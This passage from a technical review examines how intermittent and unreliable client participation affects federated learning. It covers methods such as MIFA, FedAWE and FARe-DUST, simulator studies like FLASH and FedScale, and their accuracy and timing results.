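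Small steps do not solve the problem in general. Suppose training lasts $K$ days, with $m$ blocks of hours per day and $n$ steps per block, so $T=Kmn$ steps in total. If the data arrive in random order, the standard guarantee for convex problems is an error of order $M/\sqrt{T}$, where $M$ limits the size of the model's parameters. Eichner and colleagues construct convex problems on which any method that learns from one example's loss and gradient at a time has an expected error of at least order $M/K$ when the data arrive in daily blocks. This bound does not depend on the number of steps per day, so adding phones or rounds each night cannot lower it. In these problems, what a method learns from one group becomes useful only after it returns to the other, and it can switch groups only a couple of times a day.

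The paper illustrates the scale with a Gboard model that trained for 1.2 million steps over four to five days. With $K=4$, the blocked bound is $\sqrt{mn/K}\approx 270$ times the random-order one. That ratio ignores constants. The proof gives the blocked bound a constant of 1/96, which would reduce the ratio to about three if the random-order bound's constant were 1. The blocked bound also describes a worst case, so it proves that a day-and-night cycle can slow training badly but does not measure how much it slowed Gboard's.

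One remedy is to use a different model for each block of hours. The server still trains in one continuous sequence, but it averages the models produced during each block separately. Each phone uses the average for the hours when it is usually available. This restores the random-order guarantee for the average loss across blocks, whereas training a separate model for each block from scratch would need $m$ times as many steps. In the example, group A would get a model at about 2 and group B one at about 8, and both would serve their users better than the compromise at 5. However, a phone that never qualifies for training belongs to no block.

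### Weighting updates by arrival rate

To train one model for everyone, a server can divide each client's weight by $p_k$. Each client then contributes $p_k\times n_k/p_k=n_k$ on average, as intended. In the two-group example, each update from A counts 1.11 times and each update from B 3.33 times, which moves the optimum back to 5.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability* that weighting updates by the inverse of each client's participation probability works only if the server knows the probabilities and each client's participation follows the same distribution in every round. The server can barely estimate the rate of a phone that takes part only once. Weighting also cannot help a client whose probability is zero, because it never sends an update. Rare clients make training noisy because their updates get large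 weights. In a sample of 1,000 devices from Yang and colleagues' trace, 213 were available less than 5% of the time. If they also participated that rarely, each of their updates would get a weight of more than 20.

Knowing clients' participation rates does not guarantee a better model. In the experiments from *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging*, plain FedAvg outperformed common weighted versions even when the server knew the participation weights.

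### Reusing a client's last update

Gu and colleagues proposed Memory-augmented Impatient Federated Averaging (MIFA), which doesn't need to know clients' participation probabilities. The server stores the latest update from every client. In each round, it replaces the stored updates of the clients that report, then averages all the stored updates, including those from absent clients.

MIFA avoids waiting for clients that are rarely available. If the server instead picks a cohort and waits until every member responds, the number of rounds needed grows with $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest arrival rate. With MIFA, the leading term in the number of rounds grows with the average of $1/p_k$, where $p_k$ is the arrival rate of client $k$. If 99 clients have a rate of 0.5 and one has a rate of 0.01, $1/p_{\min}$ is 100 and the average of $1/p_k$ is about 3.

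The method suits a few hundred organisations better than millions of phones. The proof assumes that every client responds in the first round and limits how long clients can then stay away. In Google's Japanese training run, 27 million of the 35.5 million available phones never contributed. Storing one update per phone would also take about 43 terabytes, even for a model with only 300,000 parameters at four bytes each. Clients can instead store their own last updates and send only the difference, but a phone that never reports still has no update to reuse.

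Gu and colleagues tested MIFA on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each of 100 clients two classes and made clients with lower-numbered classes report less often, so a client's chance of dropping out depended on its data. Averaging only the updates that arrived improved the model quickly at first, then levelled off at a worse result, particularly on CIFAR-10 and when the lowest reporting rates were very low. MIFA did about as well as using known reporting probabilities to weight the updates.

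### Availability that changes over time

A fixed weight $1/p_k$ works poorly when clients' arrival rates change from hour to hour. *Efficient Federated Learning against Heterogeneous and Non-stationary Client Unavailability* introduces FedAWE, which multiplies each update by the number of rounds since the client last took part, so an update from a client that missed nine rounds is multiplied by ten. Returning clients also start from their own last model and receive the new average only at the end of the round. The proof requires that each client's chance of being available stays above a fixed minimum in every round, and that its availability is independent of other clients and earlier rounds.

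The experiments used 100 clients whose rates depended on the image classes they held. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Fixed rates | Rates that rise and fall | Rates that sometimes reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg over the clients that report | 62.9% | 62.1% | 60.7% |
| FedAvg weighted by known rates | 63.1% | 67.3% | 66.5% |
| MIFA | 65.3% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
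| FedAWE | 66.3% | 63.5% | 63.3% |

FedAWE did best with fixed rates, but MIFA beat it in both changing conditions shown here. When rates rose and fell, FedAWE led FedAvg by 1.4 points, which is less than the spread between runs. On the two other datasets, it led FedAvg by 3 to 5 points. The classic correction, which uses known rates, added between 0.2 and 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, depending on the availability pattern.

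Another experiment in the same work was meant to show that variation over time is harmful by itself. All clients had the same rate, which followed a wave, and FedAvg's accuracy fell by over 10% as the wave grew stronger. However, the formula for the wave also lowers the average rate from 9% to 5%, so part of the drop may come from having fewer updates.

*Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) extends FedAWE to clients whose availability regularly falls to zero, as it would across time zones. It proves that FedAWE fails when two groups of clients take turns being online, because returning clients average only with their own group and the groups never mix. The new version, FedSWE, blends the previous global model into each average, as if extra clients that never go offline were holding it. It worked best with about as many of these imaginary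 clients as real ones.

FedSWE outperformed MIFA in a test with two groups of 50 clients that alternated every 50 rounds, each group holding five of the ten image classes. The FedSWE paper attributes this to MIFA's stored updates becoming outdated during long absences. FedSWE's proof, however, treats each client's participation as an independent draw.

### Devices that fail together

In *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure*, Behfar and Mortier compare independent failures with failures that spread between devices with similar availability records. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on ten simulated clients and then tested it on the clients still active. All ten stayed active when only strongly correlated devices were linked, but all ten failed at once when weakly correlated ones were linked too. Independent failures removed devices more gradually.

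The accuracy figures leave out any class that no active client holds. With one class per client, average accuracy was 73.5% with all ten clients active, 75.6% with eight and 85% with only one. If missing classes counted as errors, the last two figures would be 60.5% and 8.5%. Each class's accuracy is the same however many clients fail, which suggests that the failures affected only which clients were tested, not what the model had learned. The experiment demonstrates a loss of coverage, and shows that benchmarks can overstate accuracy when they score only the clients present.

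A further experiment included client failures during training. It compared random selection (Classic PSP) and Oort, an established selection method, with AW-PSP, a new method that favours reliable clients and then picks among them to cover as many classes as possible. Each client held data from two classes.

| Selection method | Accuracy, no added correlation | Accuracy, most correlation | Variance between classes, no added correlation | Variance between classes, most correlation |
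|---|---|---|---|---|
| AW-PSP | 33.75% | 29.78% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Classic PSP | 27.85% | 26.84% | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| Oort | 24.65% | 24.92% | 1.47 | 3.09 |

The variance measures how unevenly the model's average loss is spread across classes. Oort's accuracy hardly changed as failures became more correlated, but its variance doubled, so average accuracy alone would not have shown the harm. AW-PSP had the best results throughout, but its accuracy fell the most as correlation increased. It also needs information about which classes each client holds, which a federated server often lacks.

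### Fairness over a whole training run

In *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation*, Behfar and Mortier (2026) argue that fairness should be measured over a whole training run, since a method can treat the clients in each round equally and still neglect those that are rarely present. For each client, they add up how much the loss falls in the rounds when the client takes part, then divide by the fraction of time the client is available. Parity means that this ratio is the same for every client.

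Their method favours clients that are rarely available or have missed many rounds. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients over 50 rounds, taking client availability from Yang and colleagues' trace. Average accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 67.7% for PHP-FL, which reweights clients by their estimated participation, and 60.1% for q-FFL, which is designed to even out results between clients. The Gini coefficient of selection counts, which is zero when all clients are selected equally often, was 0.04, compared with 0.20 for PHP-FL and 0.35 for q-FFL. The comparison does not include plain FedAvg.

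The relative spread of the fairness ratio was 0.28, compared with 0.42 for PHP-FL and 0.64 for q-FFL. It fell to 0.19 when Behfar and Mortier also credited absent clients with benefits estimated from their last models. These estimates were used in the fairness calculation but not in training, and accuracy stayed at 80.43%, so the drop to 0.19 reflects a change in how fairness was measured.

Parity also conflicts with equal participation. Suppose two clients are available 90% and 30% of the time, the server selects each ten times, and both gain one unit per selection. Their ratios of gain to availability are about 11 and 33, so by this measure the server has favoured the client that is rarely available. To reach parity, the server would have to select that client a third as often as the other. Those are the same relative weights that moved the model from 5 to 2.5 in the two-group example.

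## Experiments that switch realistic client behaviour on and off

In a simulator, researchers can train the same model with realistic clients and again with ideal ones, changing only the clients' behaviour, which no operator can do with real phones. The three best-known comparisons of this kind all found that realistic clients make models less accurate, but they differ on how much accuracy is lost and on whether the loss comes mainly from slow phones or absent ones.

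### Four tasks with and without real phones

Yang and colleagues ran the first large comparison on FLASH, a simulator they built. In the realistic runs, FLASH randomly assigns each client a recorded availability trace and the speed and connection of a real phone. A client can join a round only while its trace shows the phone idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. Its update counts only if the phone stays in that state and finishes before the reporting deadline. In the idealised runs, every client is always available and works at the speed of the same mid-range phone. The server picks 100 clients per round by default and averages the updates that arrive in time.

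The four tasks were recognising handwritten characters (the FEMNIST dataset), classifying photographs of celebrities (CelebA), predicting the next word in Reddit comments, and predicting the next word in text from a smartphone keyboard app (M-Type). The availability traces came from users of the same app. Yang and colleagues trained every model with FedAvg and had clients go through their data 1, 5 or 20 times per round.

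With realistic clients, training took 1.74 times as long on average and up to 2.32 times as long. With 20 passes through the data, that added about 12 hours on FEMNIST and CelebA. Training needed 1.42 times as many rounds on average, which accounts for more than half of the slowdown. The rest came from longer rounds. These factors vary too much with the settings for a researcher to use them to correct an idealised result. In another set of FLASH runs on FEMNIST, training with realistic clients took only 1.07 times as long (5.96 hours instead of 5.56). In a third set, differences in device speed alone made training take 2.62 times as long.

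### What the 9.2% accuracy drop means

The best-known number from FLASH is an accuracy drop of "up to 9.2%", which is the average for M-Type. It must be a relative figure. Accuracy on M-Type was below 10% even with ideal clients, so a loss of 9.2 percentage points would have left a model that almost never predicted the right word. The paper also gives absolute accuracies for some FedAvg runs, which served as baselines for testing other methods:

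| Task and set of runs | Idealised clients | Realistic clients | Percentage points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, fairness tests | 82.13% | 81.22% | 0.91 | 1.1% |
| FEMNIST, compression tests | 84.1% | 83.0% | 1.1 | 1.3% |
| M-Type, fairness tests | 8.15% | 7.47% | 0.68 | 8.3% |
| M-Type, compression tests | 9.86% | 9.28% | 0.58 | 5.9% |

M-Type lost less accuracy than FEMNIST in absolute terms. Reading the headline figure as percentage points overstates the loss more than tenfold. The relative figure still matters for a keyboard, since users may notice 8% fewer correct predictions, but one can infer little from it about tasks where accuracy starts at 80%.

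The relative losses averaged 2.3% on FEMNIST, 0.5% on CelebA, 4% on Reddit and 9.2% on M-Type across the three settings for the number of local passes. The mean of these four is 4.0%, although the paper reports an overall average of 3.1%.

### Failures and absences

Yang and colleagues then switched on one kind of difference between phones at a time. In one set of runs, all phones were equally fast but were available only at the times set by their traces. In the other, they were always available but differed in speed and connection.

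| Effect compared with ideal clients | Only behaviour differs | Only devices differ |
|---|---|---|
| Relative accuracy loss, M-Type | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Relative accuracy loss, FEMNIST | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Training time, M-Type | 1.72 times | 1.26 times |
| Training time, FEMNIST | 2.34 times | 2.62 times |
| Selected clients that failed, M-Type | 2.5% | 14% |

Both kinds of difference slowed training, but behaviour accounted for nearly all the lost accuracy, even though it caused far fewer failures. The failure rate counts only clients that the server selected, so it leaves out phones that were unavailable because they were in use or away from their chargers. Behfar and Mortier found that over 60% of 1,000 phones sampled from the same recordings were available less than half of the time.

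With both kinds of difference switched on, an average of 11.6% of selected clients failed in each round, even with the deadline that gave the shortest training time. Some slow phones with a lot of data missed even this deadline. Slow training was the main cause of failure whenever the deadline was tight, while network problems caused few failures. When an interruption was the cause, the user had picked up the phone in 46% of cases, unplugged it in 37% and left Wi-Fi in 18%.

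Participation was much more uneven than one would expect from the failure rate. When the models reached their target accuracy, after 6 to 24 simulated hours, more than 30% of clients had never taken part. In the idealised runs, nearly every client had taken part within 12 hours. The busiest 30% of clients did 81% of the computation, compared with 54% in the idealised runs. The median client did 28% to 75% less computation than in the idealised runs, depending on the task.

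A short training run makes this worse. In the compression tests, the realistic M-Type run took only 1.23 simulated hours, too short to include people who charge their phones at another time of day. That may be one reason M-Type had the largest relative loss.

FLASH could still underestimate the harm because it assigns traces at random. This breaks any connection between people's habits and what they type, and such a connection biases a model. Yang and colleagues tested this on M-Type, where the text and the traces come from the same population of users, by giving clients matching traces instead of random ones. The difference was trivial compared with the gap between realistic and ideal clients. For this app, most of the harm seems to come from learning from too few people. The test covers only one week and one keyboard, so the connection could be stronger elsewhere.

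### FedScale's single figure

Papers on realistic benchmarks often cite a second comparison, by Lai and colleagues, who trained ShuffleNet, a compact image-recognition network, on OpenImage. They divided this collection of 1.3 million photographs among 13,771 clients by uploader. Their graph shows lower accuracy with recorded client behaviour than without it, and they conclude that benchmarks without such records can produce overly optimistic results.

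The graph covers one model on one dataset, and the text doesn't give the size of the gap. Elsewhere, the paper reports the effect of uneven data on the same model with FedAvg, which reached 81.37% when clients held a uniform mix of photographs and 70.27% when they held their own.

The graph also cannot show why accuracy fell, because switching on the traces changes several things at once. Phones then differ in speed and connection, are available only some of the time, and drop out if training outlasts their availability. The server also selects 30% more clients than it needs, so differences in speed affect whose data it uses.

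Lai and colleagues had every client train on 20 batches of 32 examples per round, regardless of how much data it held. A client with ten times the data therefore takes no longer than another with the same phone. This largely removes a likely source of bias seen in Meta's live system, where over-selection pushed out the clients with the most data. A benchmark in which clients go through all their data might show a larger gap.

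### Five thousand runs with a strict server

Abdelmoniem, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, reported far larger losses than Yang and colleagues, although they used the FLASH simulator and its traces. They ran about 5,000 experiments covering some 1,500 configurations of five benchmarks: FEMNIST, CelebA, Reddit, Shakespeare's plays and a synthetic dataset. They tested ideal clients, fully realistic clients, clients that differed only in their devices, and clients that differed only in their behaviour.

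In half of the fully realistic runs, accuracy was below 0.88 times the idealised baseline, and some runs never converged. On FEMNIST, with a baseline of 79.91%, a ratio of 0.88 would mean a loss of nearly ten percentage points. In FLASH's own FEMNIST runs, accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

That median describes the configurations Abdelmoniem and colleagues chose to test, which are not a sample of real deployments. Some had only low-end phones, and others used learning rates or batch sizes far from the defaults. The researchers compared every run with an idealised baseline at default settings, so some of the loss may come from poor settings and would have appeared even with ideal clients.

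The problem is clearest in the experiments on local training. By default, clients went through their data once per round, and Abdelmoniem and colleagues set the deadline to suit that. They then tried 5, 10 and 20 passes, usually without changing any other setting. A client that makes 20 passes needs about 20 times as long, so most clients missed the deadline, and nearly all of the realistic runs failed to learn. An engineer who asked phones to do 20 times the work would also extend the deadline. These failures show that the settings depend on one another, as the researchers stress, but they do not measure how much realistic phones harm a system with sensible settings.

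### Why the two studies blame different causes

The two studies also differ on the cause. Abdelmoniem and colleagues found that differences between devices generally harmed average accuracy more, while differences in behaviour harmed fairness between clients more. Yang and colleagues had found that device differences reduced accuracy by almost nothing. The disagreement is less stark in the detailed results. Among the runs that converged, device differences reduced accuracy by a factor of 1.13 to 4.1, and behavioural differences by a factor of 1.1 to 3.9.

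The mix of phones affects the size of the losses but probably doesn't explain why the two studies differ. Abdelmoniem and colleagues drew their default mix from FLASH's own device data, so Yang and colleagues' clients were probably similar. In Abdelmoniem and colleagues' runs with device differences, an average of 55% of clients had low-end phones, 44% had mid-range phones and 1% had fast ones. When the researchers varied the mix, accuracy and fairness fell as the share of low-end phones rose, and in the heaviest tasks training could fail altogether.

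The server's handling of late clients is a better explanation. Yang and colleagues describe a server that averages the updates it has when the deadline passes. In the later study, Abdelmoniem and colleagues had the server abandon the whole round unless at least 80% of the selected clients reported. They also looked for the shortest deadline that kept the average share of successful clients above 80%. Together, these choices make training very sensitive to slow phones.

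Suppose the server selects 100 clients and each finishes in time with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that the server keeps the round is

$$P(q)=\sum_{i=80}^{100}\binom{100}{i}q^{i}(1-q)^{100-i}.$$

| Chance that a client finishes in time | Rounds that the server keeps |
|---|---|
| 88.4% | More than 99% |
| 85% | 93% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 70% | 2% |

The top row uses FLASH's average failure rate of 11.6%, at which the 80% rule would hardly matter. If the average share of successful clients is just above 80%, the server discards up to 44% of its rounds, and a few more slow phones can almost stop training. In both studies, slow devices cause many clients to fail. Each failure in FLASH removes one update, but under the 80% rule it can make the server discard every client's update for that round.

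Abdelmoniem and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation. Extending deadlines to as much as twice the default raised accuracy, particularly when devices differed, though the gains eventually levelled off. Requiring more than 80% of clients to report led to more abandoned rounds, lower accuracy and, in many cases, no convergence. Lowering the requirement reduced the number of abandoned rounds, but fewer clients contributed to each update, so the model became more biased.

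They also repeated the benchmarks with data spread evenly across clients and concluded that uneven data did not explain their results. Missing updates cause little bias when clients hold similar data, but abandoned rounds slow training regardless of what data the clients hold.

The case is strong but incomplete, because the researchers usually changed one setting at a time. Their results do not show whether behaviour would become the main cause of lost accuracy, as it is in FLASH, if the server had both a generous deadline and no minimum number of updates. Running the studies' three shared tasks under both sets of rules would settle the question.

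### Unequal participation and unequal accuracy

Abdelmoniem and colleagues measured fairness with Jain's index, which compares the accuracy $x_k$ that the model achieves for each of $N$ clients:

$$J=\frac{\left(\sum_k x_k\right)^2}{N\sum_k x_k^2}=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2/\mu^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean accuracy and $\sigma^2$ its variance across clients. The index is 1 when the model is equally accurate for every client. Among runs that converged, behavioural differences reduced the index by a factor of up to 2.2, and device differences by a factor of up to 1.96.

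FLASH's results look different on the same scale. Yang and colleagues reported the mean and variance for FedAvg on two tasks, which is enough to calculate the index. It is 0.97 on FEMNIST and about 0.78 on M-Type, with both ideal and realistic clients. On FEMNIST, the 10th percentile of client performance was also the same, at 61.1%, but the 90th percentile dropped from 97.2% with ideal clients to 94.9% with realistic ones.

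A small group of phones did most of the training, but the model did not become much less accurate for the rest. This may be because traces were assigned at random, so the phones that were rarely available held the same kinds of data as the others. The same unequal participation could do more harm in a real population.

### Fewer updates or fewer people

Realistic behaviour reduces both the number of updates and the number of different clients that send them. *MDA* (Eslami Abyane, Drew and Hemmati, 2022) happened to separate these two effects. The researchers compared client populations with high, average and low availability, and set the time limit long enough that no client failed merely because it was slow. They drew 60% of each population from the corresponding part of a ranked list of real traces and 20% from each of the other two parts. The server picked ten available clients at random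 each round.

| Result | High availability | Average availability | Low availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 76.17% | 75.55% | 72.66% |
| CIFAR-10: updates received | 24,238 | 23,694 | 23,277 |
| CIFAR-10: different clients, out of 500 | 487 | 492 | 391 |
| FEMNIST: accuracy | 84.11% | 84.55% | 79.11% |
| FEMNIST: updates received | 19,846 | 19,765 | 19,730 |
| FEMNIST: different clients, out of 3,400 | 2,780 | 2,788 | 1,900 |

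On FEMNIST, the server received only 0.6% fewer updates under low availability than under high availability, but they came from 32% fewer clients, and accuracy was five percentage points lower. Going from high to average availability had little effect on the number of different clients or on accuracy. This is good evidence that accuracy fell mainly because fewer clients took part rather than because the server received fewer updates, and Eslami Abyane and colleagues give the same explanation.

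Low availability made training only 10% longer on CIFAR-10 and 7% longer on FEMNIST. Most rounds had no failures, and a failure added little time because the time limit was close to what the slowest client needed anyway. With a longer limit, the server would have waited longer for each missing client.

These results do not measure the full effect of realistic behaviour, because no run used always-available clients and even the high-availability server missed 620 of the 3,400 FEMNIST clients. Drawing the same number of clients uniformly at random would have missed about ten. But the low-availability population takes most of its clients from the least available phones, so it is harsher than a random sample. That helps explain why it lost five percentage points on FEMNIST while FLASH lost about one.

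### Three farms

Dropout looks less harmful in a small network of organisations. In *Keep It Simple*, Huang, Sohail and colleagues (2023) trained a weed-detection model on images from three farm sites and made one site at a time miss rounds at random. Site A had about 60,000 samples, site B 30,000 and site C 6,000. With all three present, accuracy was nearly 94% after 2,000 rounds.

Accuracy fell by less than 15% when site A took part in only a quarter of the rounds, and by less than 5% when site B or C did. A site that trained normally but sometimes failed to upload its model reduced accuracy by less than 4%. Failed downloads reduced accuracy more, probably because the site kept training an old copy of the model and then sent it to the server.

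Huang and colleagues conclude that plain federated averaging is surprisingly robust, but a loss approaching 15% is not negligible, and the data made the test fairly easy. Sites A and B both had images of all three weeds and of grass, so the model had examples of every class whenever either site was present. Site A also kept rejoining. If the only hospital with cases of a rare disease left the network for good, federated averaging would have no further data from which to recover its accuracy on that disease.

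### Servers that wait for absent clients

A striking recent comparison is *Client Availability in Federated Learning* (Garg, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025), which simulated 300 clients with training times of 1 to 60 seconds. The clients trained a small image-recognition model on CIFAR-10. The server chose clients with round-based and asynchronous versions of Oort, a method that favours fast clients with useful data.

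Making 20% of clients unavailable at any time, for ten minutes at a stretch, lowered accuracy after six hours by 11% in the version with rounds and by 9.5% in the asynchronous version. The clients all had similar data, so bias is an unlikely cause. The server made less progress because it did not know which clients were unavailable and waited whenever it picked one. If a server picks ten clients without checking and 20% of all clients are unavailable, at least one of the ten will be unavailable in 89% of rounds.

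With a real trace, in which only 12% to 22% of clients were available, both versions stayed at 10% accuracy, chance level for ten classes, for more than five hours, and neither completed 100 rounds. Single waits lasted up to 2.8 hours. When Garg and colleagues gave the server the whole trace in advance so that it picked only available clients, the same methods learned steadily. Their accuracy was 46 to 57 percentage points higher, depending on how unevenly the data were spread.

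A 2026 follow-up by an overlapping team, *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn*, moved from ideal to realistic conditions in steps. Cutting client availability to 50% did little harm as long as the server had information about which clients were available. Removing that information caused the largest loss.

The server in these experiments is unusual. Google's server picks only from phones that have checked in and stops waiting at the deadline, so the server with the trace is closer to Google's than the one without it. In the follow-up paper's remedy, clients similarly report changes in their status, and the server marks a client as unavailable if it does not respond within 90 seconds. The collapse to 10% therefore shows what happens when a method designed for clients that are always available is used with clients that are sometimes unavailable. It does not estimate how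 much worse a deployed model performs than it did in its benchmark.

Some recent work on realistic devices lacks an idealised run for comparison. In *Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices* (2025), low-end devices took six to nine times as long to train as the better ones, periodically dropped out, and had less influence on the model, which reached 75% accuracy after 60 rounds. Without a matching run in which every device was fast and always present, we can't tell how much the dropouts reduced accuracy.

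### The same phones again

The newer experiments are also less independent than they appear. Abdelmoniem and colleagues used FLASH's traces, and Lai and colleagues took their availability data from the same source, a recording of 136,000 phones over one week in early 2020. Eslami Abyane and colleagues rejected FLASH's data because it covered the speeds of only three phone models. They instead used a collection from Lai and colleagues, but its availability traces probably came from the same recording.

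Garg and colleagues attribute their trace to MobiPerf, a project that measures mobile networks. However, Lai and colleagues used MobiPerf only for connection speeds, and the trace Garg and colleagues describe covers more than 130,000 devices over seven days, which closely matches the FLASH recording. If the two are the same, nearly all of these results with real phones depend on how one keyboard app's users, mainly in Southeast Asia and Latin America, charged and used their phones in one week.

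## Client timing and the difference between rounds and hours

A benchmark that counts only rounds would not show the longer rounds in FLASH. To estimate training time in hours, a benchmark has to model how long each client takes and when the server stops waiting.

### How long one client takes

Hard and colleagues calculate the time that client $k$ needs in one round as

$$T_k=T_{\text{comm}}+C+\tau\,n_k.$$

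Here $T_{\text{comm}}$ is the time to download the model and upload the update, $C$ is the fixed overhead, $\tau$ is the time per training example, and $n_k$ is the number of examples the client holds. This assumes one pass through the data. With $E$ passes, the last term becomes $E\tau n_k$. In their basic set-up, which draws on experience with real applications, the medians are about 15 seconds for communication, 20 seconds for overhead and 0.2 seconds per example.

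| Part of the client's time | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 15 s | 15 s |
| Fixed overhead | 20 s | 20 s |
| Training | 20 s | 200 s |
| Total | 55 s | 235 s |

A client with ten times the data trains for ten times as long, but its total time is only 4.3 times as long. A simulator that models only training time would therefore exaggerate the gap between these clients, and one that gives every client the same time would remove it.

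The split also determines what would speed a client up. A processor twice as fast saves the smaller client 10 of its 55 seconds (18%) and the larger one 100 of its 235 (43%). Lai and colleagues plotted the timelines of five randomly picked clients, one of which would have benefited greatly from faster communication. Speeding up that client would barely have shortened the round, because another client with slow computation would still have finished last.

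### How long a round takes

If the server waits for every client, a round lasts as long as its slowest client takes. Suppose 1% of clients take 10 minutes and the rest take 1 minute, so the average client takes 1.09 minutes. A random cohort of 100 clients contains at least one slow client with probability $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$, so the average round lasts $1+9\times 0.63\approx 6.7$ minutes.

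| Cohort | Chance of at least one slow client | Average round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clients | 10% | 1.9 minutes |
| 100 clients | 63% | 6.7 minutes |
| 1,000 clients | More than 99.9% | 10 minutes |

Now suppose the server picks 130 clients and keeps the first 100 updates. The round lasts longer than a minute only if more than 30 of the 130 are slow, which practically never happens. Over 500 rounds, training takes about 8 hours instead of 56. If the slow clients' data are like everyone else's, accuracy plotted against rounds would look almost the same for both servers, and the plot would not show the 48 hours saved.

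The time saved has two costs. Thirty more phones have to start each round, and the slow 1% never contribute to the model.

### Forty-two days or four

Hard and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulations on three datasets: handwritten characters (EMNIST), small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), and posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In each dataset, they restricted one kind of data to a designated group of clients. On EMNIST, 800 of the 3,400 clients held all the digits from 0 to 4. On CIFAR-100, 125 of 500 clients held all the vehicles, and on Stack Overflow, 93,882 of 342,477 clients held all the posts tagged "math" or "c++". They call the model's accuracy on new examples of this data *straggler accuracy*.

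They compared two assumptions about speed:

- **Same speeds.** Every client draws its times from the same distributions, so the designated group is slower only if it holds more data. Clients draw new times whenever they take part, so a client with a poor connection in one round may have a good one in the next.
- **Slow group.** The designated clients are also slower in every respect. Their median times are 40 seconds for communication, 33 seconds for overhead and 0.37 seconds per example, compared with 15, 20 and 0.14 for the others.

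Over-selection was 120%, rather than Google's usual 130%. Each result is the median of ten runs. Besides FedAvg, the tests included FedAdam, a variant in which the server adapts the size of its step for each of the model's parameters. These are the Stack Overflow results with the same speeds for everyone:

| Method | Straggler accuracy | Total accuracy | Simulated training time |
|---|---|---|---|
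| FedAdam, waiting for all clients | 25.6% | 25.4% | 3,612,004 s (42 days) |
| FedAdam with over-selection | 24.9% | 25.2% | 336,140 s (3.9 days) |
| FedAvg, waiting for all clients | 23.7% | 23.6% | 3,584,260 s (41 days) |
| FedAvg with over-selection | 20.9% | 22.4% | 407,588 s (4.7 days) |

All four runs lasted 2,000 rounds, with 100 updates averaged in each. Over-selection has no advantage when training is measured in rounds, and it lowers FedAdam's straggler accuracy by 0.7 points. But it makes FedAdam almost 11 times faster in hours, because the average round takes under 3 minutes instead of 30. These are the times to process a fixed number of updates, so they don't show how long each method took to reach a given accuracy.

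The last row looks like an error. The same numbers, down to the second, appear in the paper's slow-group results, and the time fits that setting better, since FedAdam with over-selection took 408,178 seconds there. Hard and colleagues also write that over-selection did not hurt these methods on this task, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 23.7% to 20.9%. The fall probably occurred in the slow-group setting, where FedAvg also reached 23.7% when it waited for every client, but took 71 days.

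### When slow clients hold unique data

On the image datasets, the harm depended almost entirely on who the slow clients were. These results are for FedAdam:

| Dataset and client speeds | Straggler accuracy, waiting for all | Straggler accuracy, over-selection | Total accuracy, waiting for all | Total accuracy, over-selection | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, same speeds | 79.1% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 85.4% | 2.2 times |
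| EMNIST, slow group | 79.8% | 55.8% | 85.4% | 80.2% | 2.9 times |
| CIFAR-100, same speeds | 51.9% | 54.0% | 43.8% | 44.1% | 1.9 times |
| CIFAR-100, slow group | 52.2% | 41.7% | 44.2% | 42.9% | 2.3 times |

When all clients run at the same speed, over-selection discards those that were slow by chance in that round or that hold more data than most. Other clients with similar data remain in the cohort, and the discarded clients can contribute in later rounds. The small gains in the table are within the variation between runs. When one group of clients is slow, over-selection repeatedly discards the only clients that hold certain classes. Straggler accuracy on EMNIST falls by 24 points, while total accuracy falls by 5. On CIFAR-100, total accuracy falls by only 1.3 points. A researcher might accept that loss for training that is more than twice as fast, without noticing that accuracy on vehicles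 falls by 10.5 points.

Over-selection probably did not remove all the clients with the special data, although Hard and colleagues write that it did. An EMNIST round starts with 60 clients, of which 14 on average belong to the slow group, and the server discards only 10. On average, at least 4 of the 50 updates it keeps must come from the slow group, or about 8% instead of 24%. The model also recognised 56% of the digits 0 to 4, which it could not have done if it had never seen them. A benchmark with a smaller slow group, or with Google's over-selection rate of 130%, could produce a worse result.

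Stack Overflow was much less sensitive to having a slow group. When FedAdam used over-selection, its straggler accuracy was 24.8% with a slow group and 24.9% without one. People who ask about C++ mostly write the same English as other programmers, so a model can learn to predict their words from other people's posts, whereas a digit classifier can't learn to recognise a 3 from examples of 7s.

Another way to shorten rounds is to limit each client's training time. Every client trains until the limit and returns what it has learned by then. On CIFAR-100, this cut FedAvg's straggler accuracy from 47.9% to 18.3%, whereas over-selection left it at 40.5%. Slow clients completed only part of a pass through their data, while fast ones completed more than one.

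Hard and colleagues proposed FARe-DUST, which makes use of late updates. The server moves on after the first updates but adds late ones to a stored record of the round they came from. It uses these records to build "teacher" models, and later clients train partly to match a teacher's predictions. On EMNIST with a slow group, FARe-DUST reached 91.7% straggler accuracy and 87.0% total accuracy in the same time as FedAdam with over-selection. The comparison somewhat favours FARe-DUST, because the researchers tuned it for straggler accuracy but kept most settings from earlier work for FedAvg and FedAdam. Their other proposal, FeAST-on-MSG, reached 99.2% straggler accuracy but only 65.2% total accuracy, which shows the danger of tuning for straggler accuracy alone.

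### Training without rounds

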